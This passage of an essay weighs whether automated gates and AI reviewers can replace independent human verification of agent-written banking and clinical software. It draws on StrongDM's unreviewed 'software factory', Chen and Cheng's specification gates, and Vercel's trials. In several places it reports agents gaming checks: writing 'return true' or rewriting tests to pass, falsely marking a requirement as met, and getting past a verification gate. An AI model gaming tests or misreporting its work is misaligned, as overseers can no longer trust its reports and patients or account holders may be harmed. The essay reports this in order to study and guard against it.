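# AI-written financial and health software: can automated checks replace independent human verification?

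## The question and the terms it needs

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that reads a codebase, edits its files, runs the result and repeats these steps until it finishes a task. Suppose such an agent changes the code that posts customers' payments at a bank or computes drug doses in a hospital, and the change passes every automated check. Someone at the bank or hospital must decide whether those checks are enough or a person must also review the change before release.

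A few years ago the question hardly arose, because a person had written the code and, in most professional teams, a colleague read it before it went into use. Some teams now use code that no person has written or read. A mistake in a ledger or a hospital system can do far more harm than one in a photo-sharing app, where the usual result is an annoyed user and a quick fix. It can also take much longer to notice.

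### How a change reaches release

Most development pipelines run through the same stages in roughly the same order. They start from a specification, the written statement of what the software must do. For example, a specification might require a dose of 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg.

An agent then generates code from the specification and other material in the project, such as older code and instruction files. Outdated material can mislead it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a study of the logs of seven projects, cites 320 runs with the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Without a corrective instruction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed an outdated instruction file rather than the existing code.

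A compiler translates the code into a form that a computer can run, and stops if the code breaks the rules of the language. A type checker confirms that each value is of the expected kind, for example that a weight is a number rather than text. Static analysis examines the code without running it and looks for known patterns of error, such as a password left in the source. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. For example, a child of 20 kg should get 300 mg, and an adult of 80 kg should get 1,000 mg because the cap applies.

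Any of these checks is a gate if it blocks a change until the change passes. In *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Chen and Cheng (2026) describe a project-management system whose code must pass 28 gates and about 1,300 generated tests. One of the gates applies 188 rules.

A second AI can also review the change. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for defects before it can be merged into the shared codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a retrospective analysis found that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. That counts in favour of the automated reviewer, because skilled engineers had missed these bugs, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

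Many pipelines still include a person. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, use "harness" for everything that surrounds the model: its access to tools and project files, its permissions, the checks on its output, the logs, and human approval. Approval helps only if the agent does what the person approved. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a taxonomy of six ways a harness can execute something other than what was approved.

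Release puts the new version into use, often for a small share of users at first. During monitoring, the team watches for crashes, slow responses and complaints, and restores the previous version if something looks wrong. This works well for much software, but restoring old code does not undo a payment that has left the bank or a dose that a patient has taken. Financial and health software therefore depends more on the checks before release.

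### Why people read less of the code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Mandl and Mandl note that Google put AI's share of its new code at more than a quarter in 2024. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that this share rose to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the code.

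Both companies build AI models and have a strong incentive to use them, so their figures are probably higher than those for the rest of the industry. EconoTimes also reports a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the code-analysis company Sonar. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

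Human reading has not sped up as much as code production. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company rightly warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have more lines to read. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

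This seems to have happened already elsewhere. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, writes that her team's bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, found that engineers at large companies often save time writing code but spend it auditing and verifying the result. By November 2026, Cawley (2026) had reported in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* on a study that found verification had not kept pace.

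Large changes add to the difficulty. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, describes a change that touched 189 files of a 717,725-line application. He argues that beyond a certain size, a change can't realistically be held for human review, because no reviewer can keep all its dependencies in mind. He released this one without anyone reading the code. He also cites data from thousands of developers who proposed more changes with AI assistance, while review times rose by up to 91% and overall delivery stayed flat.

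Giving reviewers more time would not fully solve the problem, because AI-written code gives them fewer clues that something is wrong. A programmer who misunderstands a requirement sometimes leaves traces, such as awkward code or code that does not compile. Chen and Cheng point out that a language model can express the same misunderstanding fluently. Its code may drop a field or reverse a condition and still look right to someone skimming it. Alenezi (2026) similarly concludes in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, a review of 23 studies, that such code is often correct in its syntax but wrong in its meaning.

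### What a check can establish

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the software matches its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification matches what users, patients or accounts need. If the dosing code returns 300 mg for a 20 kg child, it matches the line quoted above. Comparing the code with the specification cannot show whether 15 mg per kilogram is the right rule for the children on that ward, which is a matter of validation.

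Chen and Cheng describe this with four letters: S for the specification, P for the program, T for the tests and W for the world. Machines can check that the program and the tests each conform to the specification, and that the program passes the tests. Chen and Cheng leave it to people to judge whether the specification fits the world. If it does not, the result can be a false green, in which every check passes although the software is wrong.

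A structural check examines the form of the code: its types, fields, layers and required parts, and its agreement with a written specification. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) proposes a method in which the user specifies the data types, the boundaries between modules, the inputs and outputs of each function, and the invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. A coding agent then fills in the rest. In the paper's experiments, an agent made fewer errors with a structural description than with one that covered only end-to-end behaviour. This is good evidence that structure helps an agent build what its user intended. However, a structural check cannot show whether the user intended the right dose, because it does not test the dosing rule in the specification.

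Tests depend on a test oracle, the standard for judging whether a result is right. In the dosing example, the oracle is the expected value of 300 mg. Sometimes a strong oracle exists before the work starts. Abenhaïm recounts how Claude agents took 11 days to translate 535,496 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. The new version had to pass an existing test suite of a million assertions.

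His own change had no such oracle. He wanted an AI response to keep running after the user closed its window, and no test covered this because the software had never done it. He used a specification written by the agent as the reference. Teams implementing a new accounting rule or dosing protocol often have no oracle either, so someone has to work out the right answers another way. If an agent misreads the rule and writes both the code and the expected values, both will contain the same mistake and the tests will pass.

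This makes it important who does the checking. IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence: the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem, so they are less likely to inherit the developers' assumptions.
- Managerial independence: a separate organisation runs the checking, chooses what to examine and how, and reports what it finds without needing the developers' approval.
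- Financial independence: the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot end an awkward inquiry by cutting its funds.

Independent human verification requires a competent person who did not produce the work and does not answer to those who did. Ordinary code review seldom meets this standard, because the reviewer, though not the author of the change, usually answers to the same manager and works to the same deadline. An automated pipeline might therefore do as well as the code review it replaces and still fall short of independent verification.

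AI checkers raise the same question of independence. In Abenhaïm's project, a fresh session of the agent that had written the code checked it against the finished specification. A fresh session has no memory of the reasoning behind the code, which gives it some technical independence, but it uses the same underlying model. The project had no managerial or financial independence, since one person maintained the software, ran the agent and decided when to stop.

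### Ledgers and patient care

Financial software uses double-entry posting, which records each transaction in the ledger as debits and credits of equal total. When a customer pays a $500 invoice by bank transfer, the seller's software posts two lines, a $500 debit and a $500 credit.

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $500 | |
| Accounts receivable (money that customers owe) | | $500 |

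When a customer pays an invoice, the debit raises the bank balance and the credit lowers what customers owe. The rule that debits must equal credits is a very old check, and a program can apply it to every entry. It catches a missing line or a figure mistyped on one side, but not a payment recorded in the wrong customer's account, because the debits and credits are still equal.

Clinical software is software whose output affects a patient's diagnosis, treatment or monitoring, whether or not the law classes it as a medical device. It includes dose calculators, prescribing systems, the programs inside infusion pumps, the systems that deliver laboratory results, and the alarms on bedside monitors. A function that converts pounds to kilograms also counts if a dose depends on it, but a hospital's payroll system does not.

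Errors in financial and health software can go unnoticed. Chen and Cheng borrow a comparison from the architect Christopher Alexander. When a roof leaks in a traditional village, the people who live under it get wet, so they find the fault without any special instrument and can often mend it themselves. Software has no such natural signal, because a wrong balance or dose looks like any other number on the screen. The person it harms is rarely the person who could spot it, and neither is likely to be the programmer.

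One faulty rule in a ledger applies to every transaction it covers, perhaps thousands in a night. The resulting balances go into interest charges, tax returns and published accounts. Staff may find the error only when they reconcile the ledger with outside records such as bank statements, and even that check can miss a payment recorded in the wrong customer's account, because the total still matches the bank's. Accountants can reverse the entries later, but by then people may have lent, paid or invested money relying on the wrong figures.

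Errors are even harder to notice on a hospital ward, because sick patients get worse for many reasons and staff can easily attribute the effect of a wrong dose to the illness. Other systems may copy the wrong value from the patient's record, and the next calculation may use it.

### AI-written code and AI inside the product

Whether an agent may write dosing code is a separate question from whether an AI model may choose the dose. An agent that writes a dose calculator finishes its work before the calculator is used for any patient. The ward then runs ordinary code, which normally gives the same answer to the same inputs. People can read it, test it and keep it unchanged for years.

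A language model that reads a patient's chart and proposes a dose is part of the running product. Its answers can vary from one occasion to the next, and no line of code states the rule behind them. Whether such a model prescribes well is a separate question from whether an agent can write reliable code, such as a calculator that a hospital tests before use. Evidence on either question does little to answer the other. A single product can raise both, and its makers then need to answer each separately.

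People in the field give four main answers about the code itself. Some developers would release code that no person has read, provided that it passes enough automated tests and AI reviews. Others, including Chen and Cheng, would have machines enforce the code's structure while people take responsibility for the specification and judge whether it fits real-world conditions. Advocates of formal methods would replace code review with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Defenders of independent human verification say that a competent person from outside the project must still check the work before release when an error could do serious harm.

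## The case for releasing code that no person has read

StrongDM sells software that controls which people and programs can reach a company's databases, servers and other sensitive systems. In July 2025 its co-founder and chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, formed a three-person team that agreed on its first day to write no code by hand. McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (February 2026) describes the result as a "software factory" in which people must not write or review code.

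McCarthy traces the idea to October 2024, when Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5. When earlier models were left to work on a program for a long time, they accumulated mistakes until the program stopped working. He writes that long runs with the new version began to make programs more correct.

### How the factory works

People begin by stating what they want. This can be a full specification, but StrongDM's *The Principles* also allows a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase. Agents then write the code and test it.

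Ordinary tests soon proved too weak. Some agents passed narrow tests by writing "return true", which reports success whatever the input and does nothing useful. An agent could also rewrite a test stored with the code to match whatever the code did.

The team therefore turned to scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish. One might have a new engineer request two hours' access to a database, receive it, and lose it when the time runs out. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase so that the coding agents cannot fit their code to them. Machine-learning researchers similarly keep a holdout set, which is data they use only for testing.

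StrongDM's software works with other companies' services, and thousands of test runs an hour would exceed those services' usage limits. The team had agents build working copies of six of them: Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The programmer and writer Simon Willison saw the copies on a visit in October 2025. He writes in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that, as he understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that responded as the service would. The team can also use the copies to test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real service.

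Much of StrongDM's software itself contains language models, whose output varies, so the team replaced pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

Suppose agents run 50 scenarios 20 times each, and an AI judge accepts 985 of the 1,000 runs, for a satisfaction score of 98.5%. The agents then use the results to repair the code, and run it again until the holdout scenarios pass consistently. This feedback weakens the safeguard somewhat, because a holdout set becomes less informative each time developers adjust a system in response to its results, even if the system never sees the set.

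StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the finished code to the weights of a neural network, the millions of numbers that determine its output. People judge a network by what it does rather than by reading its weights, and StrongDM proposes to judge code the same way.

### Four premises

The case for releasing code that no person has read rests on four premises: reading code is a poor substitute for observing what it does, machines can test far more behaviour than any reviewer can, AI models keep improving, and reviewers have more useful work to do. If all four are true, making reviewers read every change takes a great deal of their time and adds little safety.

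There is good evidence that ordinary review is weak. Monperrus, in *The End of Code Review*, cites research at Microsoft that found reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the author's intent, and seldom catch deep errors of logic. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people at the web-hosting company had approved more than half of the pull requests (proposed changes, or PRs) in one large codebase without comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

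However, this doesn't show that observing behaviour is enough. Scenarios describe what users should be able to do, so they can miss a security flaw that lets someone do something nobody thought to describe. Cloudflare's AI agents worked against more than 1,700 existing tests when they built a version of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, yet cubic, a software vendor, found a critical flaw in it that let users bypass the login check. Likewise, a customer who sees an invoice marked "paid" is satisfied even if the software has posted the money to the wrong account.

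The second premise is true of volume, since no reviewer can work through thousands of scenarios an hour. But the value of those runs depends on how closely the copies match the real services. If the imitation of Okta differs from the real Okta, StrongDM's code can pass every run and still fail in use. A commenter in Hacker News' *Software factories and the agentic moment* objected that the copies only push the problem back a layer. Taylor, who built them, replied to such doubts that he aimed for full compatibility and tested the copies against the services' most popular public client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to them. That is a sensible check, but StrongDM has published no figures on how accurate the copies are.

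Satisfaction also counts all failures equally. The 15 rejected runs in the example might produce clumsy messages or give a stranger access to a database. For a bank that posts a million transactions a night, even 99.9% satisfaction would leave 1,000 unsatisfactory transactions. The AI judge may also miss the same errors as the coding agent, and a long series of clean runs does not by itself prove that failures are rare.

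Models have improved. Monperrus cites SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public Python projects. An early system built on GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of them, and by late 2025 the best agents solved more than 70% on the public leaderboard. But SWE-bench counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's existing tests, so it measures how well agents work when good tests already exist. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they may also find subtler ways to pass a test without solving the problem. Progress therefore strengthens the case for letting agents write code more than the case for trusting any particular set of checks.

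The fourth premise is about money and attention. Monperrus reports that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and that authors often wait more than a day for a response. In a talk summarised in Heavybit's *Validation, Digital Clones & The Case for Rapid Fire Bets*, McCarthy treats software development as a way of allocating capital, in which agents make many quick bets on cloned systems and the team keeps those that pay off. This makes sense when a lost bet costs only the developer's money, but in a hospital the patient bears much of the loss.

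Releasing unread code can also require heavy spending on AI. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room to improve. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month and says the approach would interest him far less at that price. Teams that stop reading code also lose knowledge of it. One developer, hubreb, recounts that once an AI pipeline reviewed every change, colleagues stopped reading code they had not written. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a similar experience on a team that made review optional. The author lost touch with colleagues' work and missed the improvements that human reviewers used to suggest.

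Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same progress. He argues that agents now write code so well that the hard part is deciding whether to trust it, which makes review "the most leveraged skill in software". Vercel's results suggest a middle course. After it stopped requiring review of low-risk changes, human reviewers got to large high-risk changes in 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Both results support moving human attention to risky code, which StrongDM's rule would leave unread.

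### What StrongDM has published

StrongDM has published its rules and methods but no defect counts, satisfaction scores or record of defects that its checks missed. The team has released some software, including a store for AI conversation histories with about 32,000 lines of code that anyone can inspect. For its coding agent, Attractor, the team published only a specification in three documents and invited readers to have their own agents build it. Neither release shows how often the factory's code has failed in use. Several commenters on Hacker News complained about the lack of such data, and one asked for graphs of how often the models had departed from the specification.

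Willison was still impressed. Within three months, three people had built a system for running their agents, copies of half a dozen services, and many simulated users to test against those copies. He called it a glimpse of one possible future. He also thinks the most consequential question in software development may be how to prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests. His visit is good evidence that the team could build quickly, but a demonstration doesn't show how often the software fails.

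Willison says security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code, and a former StrongDM customer wrote on Hacker News that he would never recommend the company again. StrongDM's *Factory* lists among its products StrongDM ID, which manages identities and sign-in. A flaw in such a product could let an intruder into the systems of every company that relies on it. The list does not include StrongDM's main access product, so it is unclear how much of the software customers were already using came from the factory.

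Another security company, Delinea, soon bought StrongDM. Ordman (2026) announced the completed deal on 5 March 2026 in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, but did not say whether the ban on human review would continue. Two weeks later, Delinea and the security-key maker Yubico announced a product for software factories that requires a person to approve important steps, such as a release, with a physical key. Yubico (2026) describes the key's signature as proof that a particular person was present and approved the action, but the signature does not prove that this person read the code.

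McCarthy has since founded a company, Diffusion. According to his conference biography on Sched, he now builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", so he evidently considers the method suitable for more than low-risk software.

### Other teams

The most useful figures come from Vercel, which had a language model label each change high-risk or low-risk and then let an agent approve the low-risk ones. Vercel later reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. It calculates with 95% confidence that the true revert rate for unreviewed low-risk changes is below 0.6%.

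This is encouraging, but the two groups may not have been alike, because engineers could still ask for a review and may have done so for the changes that worried them. Engineers also revert a change only after someone notices a problem, which happens quickly with a broken web page but can take months with a wrong interest calculation.

More importantly for finance and health, Vercel still requires a person to review changes to payments, authentication, security and data integrity. Its labelling model marks 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes as low-risk. A separate rule sends changes in certain protected parts of the code to a person whatever the label, which should catch some of these. Human review can also fail, as the one rollback linked to an incident during the trial involved a change that the model had correctly marked high-risk and a person had approved.

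Twill, a hiring marketplace, is a smaller example. *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (Cate, 2026) describes its move to agent-built software. *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) reports that the two people who run Twill's factory merged 31 changes in April 2026 and 931 in November. Urgent fixes to the live product did not grow at the same pace. There were eight in August, when the platform launched, and seven of them corrected defects. There were four in November, and one of them corrected a defect.

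At Twill, review agents examine each change. Cate also describes an effective defence against the "return true" problem. Whenever an agent fixes a bug, it must undo the fix, show that a named test now fails, and then restore the fix. This catches tests that pass whatever the code does. People still approve database changes, check how many records they will affect, and try the product after each release. Cate does not say whether anyone reads the rest of the code.

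Mirage, another software company, no longer requires human review for most changes. *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, written by its engineers, explains how the company reconciled this with SOC 2, a common audit standard for companies that hold customers' data. It reports a 146% rise in code changes over a year, adjusted for headcount.

Companies in finance and health have mostly described a more cautious approach. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,000 merged changes a week, but according to *AI Writes the Code, Humans Review It* (2026), people review them. The technology chief of a payments platform that serves more than a hundred financial firms told Senecki and Wysoczański (2026) that every change must have a named human owner. Zocdoc, whose software serves patients and healthcare providers, merges 80% more changes per engineer each week by one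 measure, and says it designs its AI practices around human accountability. These are only three companies, and a bank or hospital supplier that had stopped reviewing code might not disclose it.

Even Monperrus, who wants to end mandatory review for most code, would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must be legally responsible. Much of the software used for ledgers and patient care falls into one of these groups.

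### Who answers for unread code

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the law is based on the assumption that someone looked at the work. If an access system fails because of an error that no person saw, the blame might fall on the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. Customers could not easily protect themselves in advance. A vendor could truthfully tell them that agents wrote the code and that its satisfaction score was high enough, but no industry standard defines what score is enough. Vendors' contracts also still carry disclaimers written for software made by people.

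One reply is that a company can take responsibility for a product without reading every line of it. In *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates*, Osmani (2026) wants software factories to have an owner, and a payments company can name a person responsible for each change. This would settle whom to hold responsible for a failure but would not ensure that this person knew enough to prevent it, though a reviewer who approves a change in under five minutes may not know enough either.

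Stanford Law School also warns that when unread software fails, nobody may know why or how to fix it, because the people who once understood such code will have lost the skill. Defenders can reply that code, unlike the weights of a neural network, stays readable, so engineers and agents can study it after a failure. But people who have never seen the code will take longer to understand it, and a faulty ledger may keep posting wrong entries in the meantime.

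The same essay suggests that vendors confident enough to drop human review could offer a new kind of warranty, tied to satisfaction scores or to how closely their simulated services match the real ones. As of February 2026, no vendor had done so. Insurers had no way to price the risk, and investors would have seen the warranty as an unnecessary liability.

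## The case for structural gates under specifications that people own

Chen and Cheng also let agents write code that people do not routinely read. People approve the specifications and the rules, and ordinary programs with no language model in them check the code against both, so no AI judge decides whether the code is good enough. If this works, a bank could have agents write its ledger software while its accountants kept control of what the ledger must do.

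The method treats the model that writes the code as permanently unreliable. Chen and Cheng call this a trust policy and make no prediction about how good models will become. The policy is sensible where errors can do serious harm, because a better model makes a correct program more likely, but a hospital still needs evidence about the particular program it is about to install.

### Who decides what

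The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, an agent writes code from a specification, the gates check it, and the agent repairs whatever fails. A person may answer a question about the specification but does not judge the code. The specification and the gates stay fixed while the loop runs.

The agent receives each batch of violations with the offending code, the broken rule and a pointer to the document that explains the rule. After each repair, earlier gates run again in case the agent has broken something else. If the number of violations doesn't fall for three rounds in a row, the loop stops and a person takes over.

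In the outer loop, people watch how the system behaves, revise the specification and decide whether to change the rules. An agent may draft and even make a change to a rule, but only a person can approve it. Chen and Cheng give a good reason for this. A model tends to fall back on patterns common in its training code, and if it could amend the rules, it might gradually change them to fit those patterns.

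The gates' recorded verdicts are better protected than the rule documents. A guard blocks the agent from writing to the verdicts. The agent can still edit the rule documents, and the team relies on consistency checks to flag any change a person has not approved.

### Following one field through the gates

The 28 blocking gates fall into five kinds.

| Kind of gate | Number | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
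| Specification quality | 1 | The format and consistency of the specification files, using 39 rules |
| Tests | 1 | Whether every test passes twice, once with data held in memory and once with a real database |
| Structural | 18 | Whether the code and tests for one user task match its specification |
| Closeout | 7 | Whether the parts of a larger unit fit together |
| Rule review | 1 | 188 rules, mostly about how this team builds software |

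One of the 188 rules forbids the core code from reading the computer's clock directly, so tests can supply the time and get the same result on every run.

The structural gates are easiest to understand by following a single piece of data. The system that Chen and Cheng built manages projects by the Scrum method, in which teams work in short fixed periods called sprints. Suppose the specification for creating a sprint declares a field called "goal". The field then has to survive several steps:

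1. The user's browser sends the goal, and the code that receives the request must have a place for it.
2. The service that creates sprints must read the goal and pass it on.
3. The sprint object must hold it under the right name and type.
4. The system stores each change as an event, so the "sprint created" event must include the goal.
5. A mapper, which converts data from one form to another, must copy the goal into the form that the database keeps.
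6. When the system rebuilds or displays the sprint, the goal must come back.

If the service drops the goal at the second step, the code still compiles. The request is valid, the sprint is valid without a goal, and the database stores what it receives. A reviewer who opens any one file may see nothing wrong. The field gates find the fault because they compare the code with the specification at every step. A payment system could lose a currency code in the same way, and a prescribing system could lose a recorded allergy.

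Ordinary checks often miss structural faults, where one part of a project contradicts another, such as a field called "user_name" in one file and "username" in the next. In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) had two models produce 336 pieces of code for ten established projects. They found 67 structural faults, 65 of which had passed type checks, tests and security scans.

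They also scanned 43 public projects written largely or wholly by AI and flagged faults in 35. One was a voice-controlled stock-trading program with 92 findings, including an infinite loop. The controlled runs used models from 2024. One detector can also mistake a real software package for a missing one, so the reported share of affected projects may be too high. But there is little reason to think that type checks and tests have become better at spotting contradictions between files, which makes a good case for adding gates that check for them.

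### What it means to pass

The method takes its idea of correctness from Christopher Alexander, who argued that designers cannot see directly that a building suits its surroundings and can only notice particular ways in which it does not, which he called misfits. Chen and Cheng turn this into a definition:

fit(a) holds if and only if m(a) = 0 for every m in M

Here *a* is a program together with its tests, and *M* is the list of misfits that a machine can check for. Each *m* gives 1 if its misfit is present and 0 if absent, judged against a fixed set of specifications and rules. A program fits when no misfit on the list is present.

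The definition covers only the faults on the list, so the question becomes how complete the list is, rather than how good the model is. A ledger's list would include debits that don't equal credits from the first day, but it would include a fee recorded in the wrong account only if someone had thought of that fault and found a way for a program to check for it.

The claim also requires that every listed check ran. If a gate searches for payment code in a folder that someone has renamed, it finds no files and therefore no violations, so it passes. Chen and Cheng write M_eval for the checks that a run evaluated, and accept a claim of fit only if M_eval = M. Their software counts a gate that could not run as skipped, and they reject a rebuild with any skipped gate. The software does not yet do the same for every check inside a gate.

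When Chen and Cheng audited their own gates, they found that some had passed only because the set of files they scanned had shrunk unnoticed. Others still enforced rules the team had abandoned. The team now tests its gates on samples of good and bad code and confirms in real runs that the gates scan the files they are meant to.

*IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a different gated method that had similar trouble. In early versions, the agent itself marked each requirement as met. One requirement was a table showing which kinds of criticism each part of the design had been through. Agents consistently marked this requirement as met, although the table almost never existed.

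A later version would not let a project advance until a separate program had confirmed that its tests passed. That program failed to register the results in 4 of 12 projects. In all four, the agent got past the gate by feeding it real test output, and reported doing so. The gate could not have stopped fake output either. Moreira concludes that a gate must let good work through as well as stop bad work, because otherwise agents will learn to get around it.

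Sample code only partly tests a gate, because the people who write the samples tend to include the faults they already have in mind. In *scicode-lint*, Samsonau (2026) reports a checker for scientific code that scored 97.7% on its own test files. On code from published papers not used in its development, only 54% of its warnings were correct. That checker relies on a small language model, so fixed rules should be steadier, but a bank should still test its gates on real code with known defects before trusting them.

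### The relation that no machine decides

Chen and Cheng write their model of specification, program, tests and world as S = P = T = W. The equals signs stand for agreement, and the model contains four relations:

- The program agrees with the specification (S = P). Every declared field, error and operation has a counterpart in the code.
- The tests agree with the specification (S = T). Every scenario has a test, unless the specification postpones it, and the test checks the right kind of outcome.
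- The program passes the tests.
- The specification agrees with the world (S = W).

None of the first three, which machines check, amounts to a mathematical proof that the program behaves correctly for every input.

People have to judge the fourth, because a machine works only from descriptions of the world. Chen and Cheng call the source of a requirement its primary context and any written version of it a proxy. If a hospital decides on a maximum dose, that decision is the primary context, and the line in the specification that records it is a proxy. The two can differ when the hospital changes its decision, when an update reaches only some of the copies, or when someone records the figure incorrectly.

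An outdated specification can produce a false green. Suppose the hospital lowers its maximum dose from 1,000 mg to 750 mg and nobody updates the specification. The program still matches the specification, so it passes every test and gate, but patients can still receive up to 1,000 mg.

Machines can prevent some drift. At the start of each session, the harness compares the version numbers and library names in the team's documents with the software actually installed. A hospital could do something similar for doses if it kept them in one authoritative file that programs could read. A person would still have to decide whether the figures in the file were right.

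### Tests that agree with the wrong rule

Chen and Cheng identify the agreement between specification and tests as the weakest of the three relations that machines check. A language model turns each scenario into a test, and the gates check only the test's structure. They confirm that the test exists, checks the right kind of outcome, and mentions any states or quoted values in the scenario. A mismatched number or date triggers only a warning.

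That may be tolerable in a project-management tool. In financial and clinical software, the expected result is very often a number or a date, so the most important part of the test would get the weakest check.

The project also uses mutation testing, which measures how sensitive tests are to changes in the code. A tool makes a small change, called a mutant, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". It then runs the tests. If one fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant, and if all of them pass, they have missed the change. The tool that Chen and Cheng used reports:

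test strength = mutants killed ÷ mutants in code that the tests run

Their four main units scored between 95% and 100%, which shows that the tests do more than run the code and report success. The measure excludes mutants in code that no test runs.

Mutation testing can catch faults that a large, passing test suite misses. In one of Moreira's projects, an agent had written a safety check that could never trigger, yet all 62 tests passed. The clue was that disabling the check broke only 2 tests, whereas another mutation broke 14.

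But tests can get a perfect mutation score even when the answers they check for are wrong. Suppose the rule is 15 mg per kilogram up to 1,000 mg, and an agent misreads the maximum as 1,100 mg in both the program and the test. For an 80 kg adult, the program returns 1,100 mg, which is 100 mg too much, and the test passes. If a mutant removes the maximum, the program returns 1,200 mg, so the test fails and the mutant counts as killed.

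Chen and Cheng propose three remedies. The easiest is a gate that traces every expected value in a scenario to a check in its test, which would probably catch the 1,100 mg error. Another is to change a value in the specification, have the model rewrite only the test, and confirm that the unchanged program now fails it. The most thorough is to replace the model with a fixed translator that derives tests directly from scenarios. None was in place when they wrote. A team that builds dosing or posting software should use at least the first, but the translator would be better because it removes one chance for the model to misread the rule.

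### What the project produced

Development began in July 2025. The team repeatedly deleted all the generated server code and had agents rebuild it from empty folders, including after each change of model. Every rebuild also had to pass end-to-end tests that people maintained by hand and that ran through the system's existing web pages. This gave the team a fixed standard that the agents could not rewrite along with the code.

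| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| 64 specifications | about 40,000 lines |
| Production code | about 24,000 lines |
| About 1,300 generated tests | about 40,000 lines |
| Documents explaining the team's patterns | about 57,000 lines |
| Scripts, with their own tests | about 130,000 lines |

In the latest rebuild of each unit, every blocking gate ran and passed. This is good evidence that the specifications and rules contain enough information for agents to reproduce the system. That would help a bank replace old code without losing track of what the code did.

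The method required more than five lines of scripts for each line of production code, though. The model also wrote the gate scripts, but Chen and Cheng decided what each should check. They did not measure how much work the gates or the specifications took, so we don't know whether the method takes less work than having people review the code.

Owning the specifications is also less simple than it sounds. The authors wrote the first one of each type largely by hand, then reviewed and revised later ones that the model drafted from diagrams, workshop results and an earlier example. People who approve code in a few minutes could just as easily rush through a long specification. But about half of the 40,000 lines are formatting and repeated structure, and the material that needed the most judgement, such as scenarios, requirements and rules of behaviour, comes to about 11,000 lines.

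Between 1 March and 16 August 2026, the rule-review gate ran 5,807 times and produced 216,148 violation reports. Most were repeats, because the gate reports a fault on each run until an agent repairs it. Counting each rule once per file leaves 1,748 distinct sites, with an average of about 124 reports per site.

Six of the eight rules broken at the most sites concerned the team's own conventions for tests. Another required every command to carry an identity for auditing, which a bank or hospital would want. The gate often caught agents breaking local rules, but the figures don't measure how many faults it missed.

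### Defects that got past the gates

The final check of each rebuild repeatedly found faults that inspections of individual parts had missed. One service never read an input field that the specification declared. A change in one part of the system should have triggered a reaction in another, but no agent had connected them. A mapper lost information when it rebuilt stored data. Some error-handling code could never run, so users would have seen a general server error instead of a specific one.

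A ledger could have equivalent errors. A payment might arrive without anything marking the invoice as paid, or a refund might go through without anything reversing the tax. Each part works on its own, but the link between them is missing.

Chen and Cheng require the team to fix such a defect and then either add or repair a gate that would catch that class of defect, or record a decision to cover it by other means. This is one of the best features of the method, because each escaped defect leads to a change that makes a repeat less likely. But somebody has to notice the defect first, and on a hospital ward the first sign of a missing check may be harm to a patient.

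There was also no blocking gate that compared the web pages with the server. An agent had generated the pages once and a person had tried them out, but the two sides gradually came to use different field names, date formats and lists of permitted values. Unit tests and type checks kept passing on both sides, and only the end-to-end tests revealed the problem. Hospitals run many systems from different suppliers that exchange data, so similar mismatches could develop wherever one supplier's gates don't check the connection to another's system.

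The paper gives examples of defects that escaped the gates but does not count them. Readers therefore cannot work out what share of defects the gates caught, which is what a bank or hospital would most want to know.

### Why written instructions are not enough

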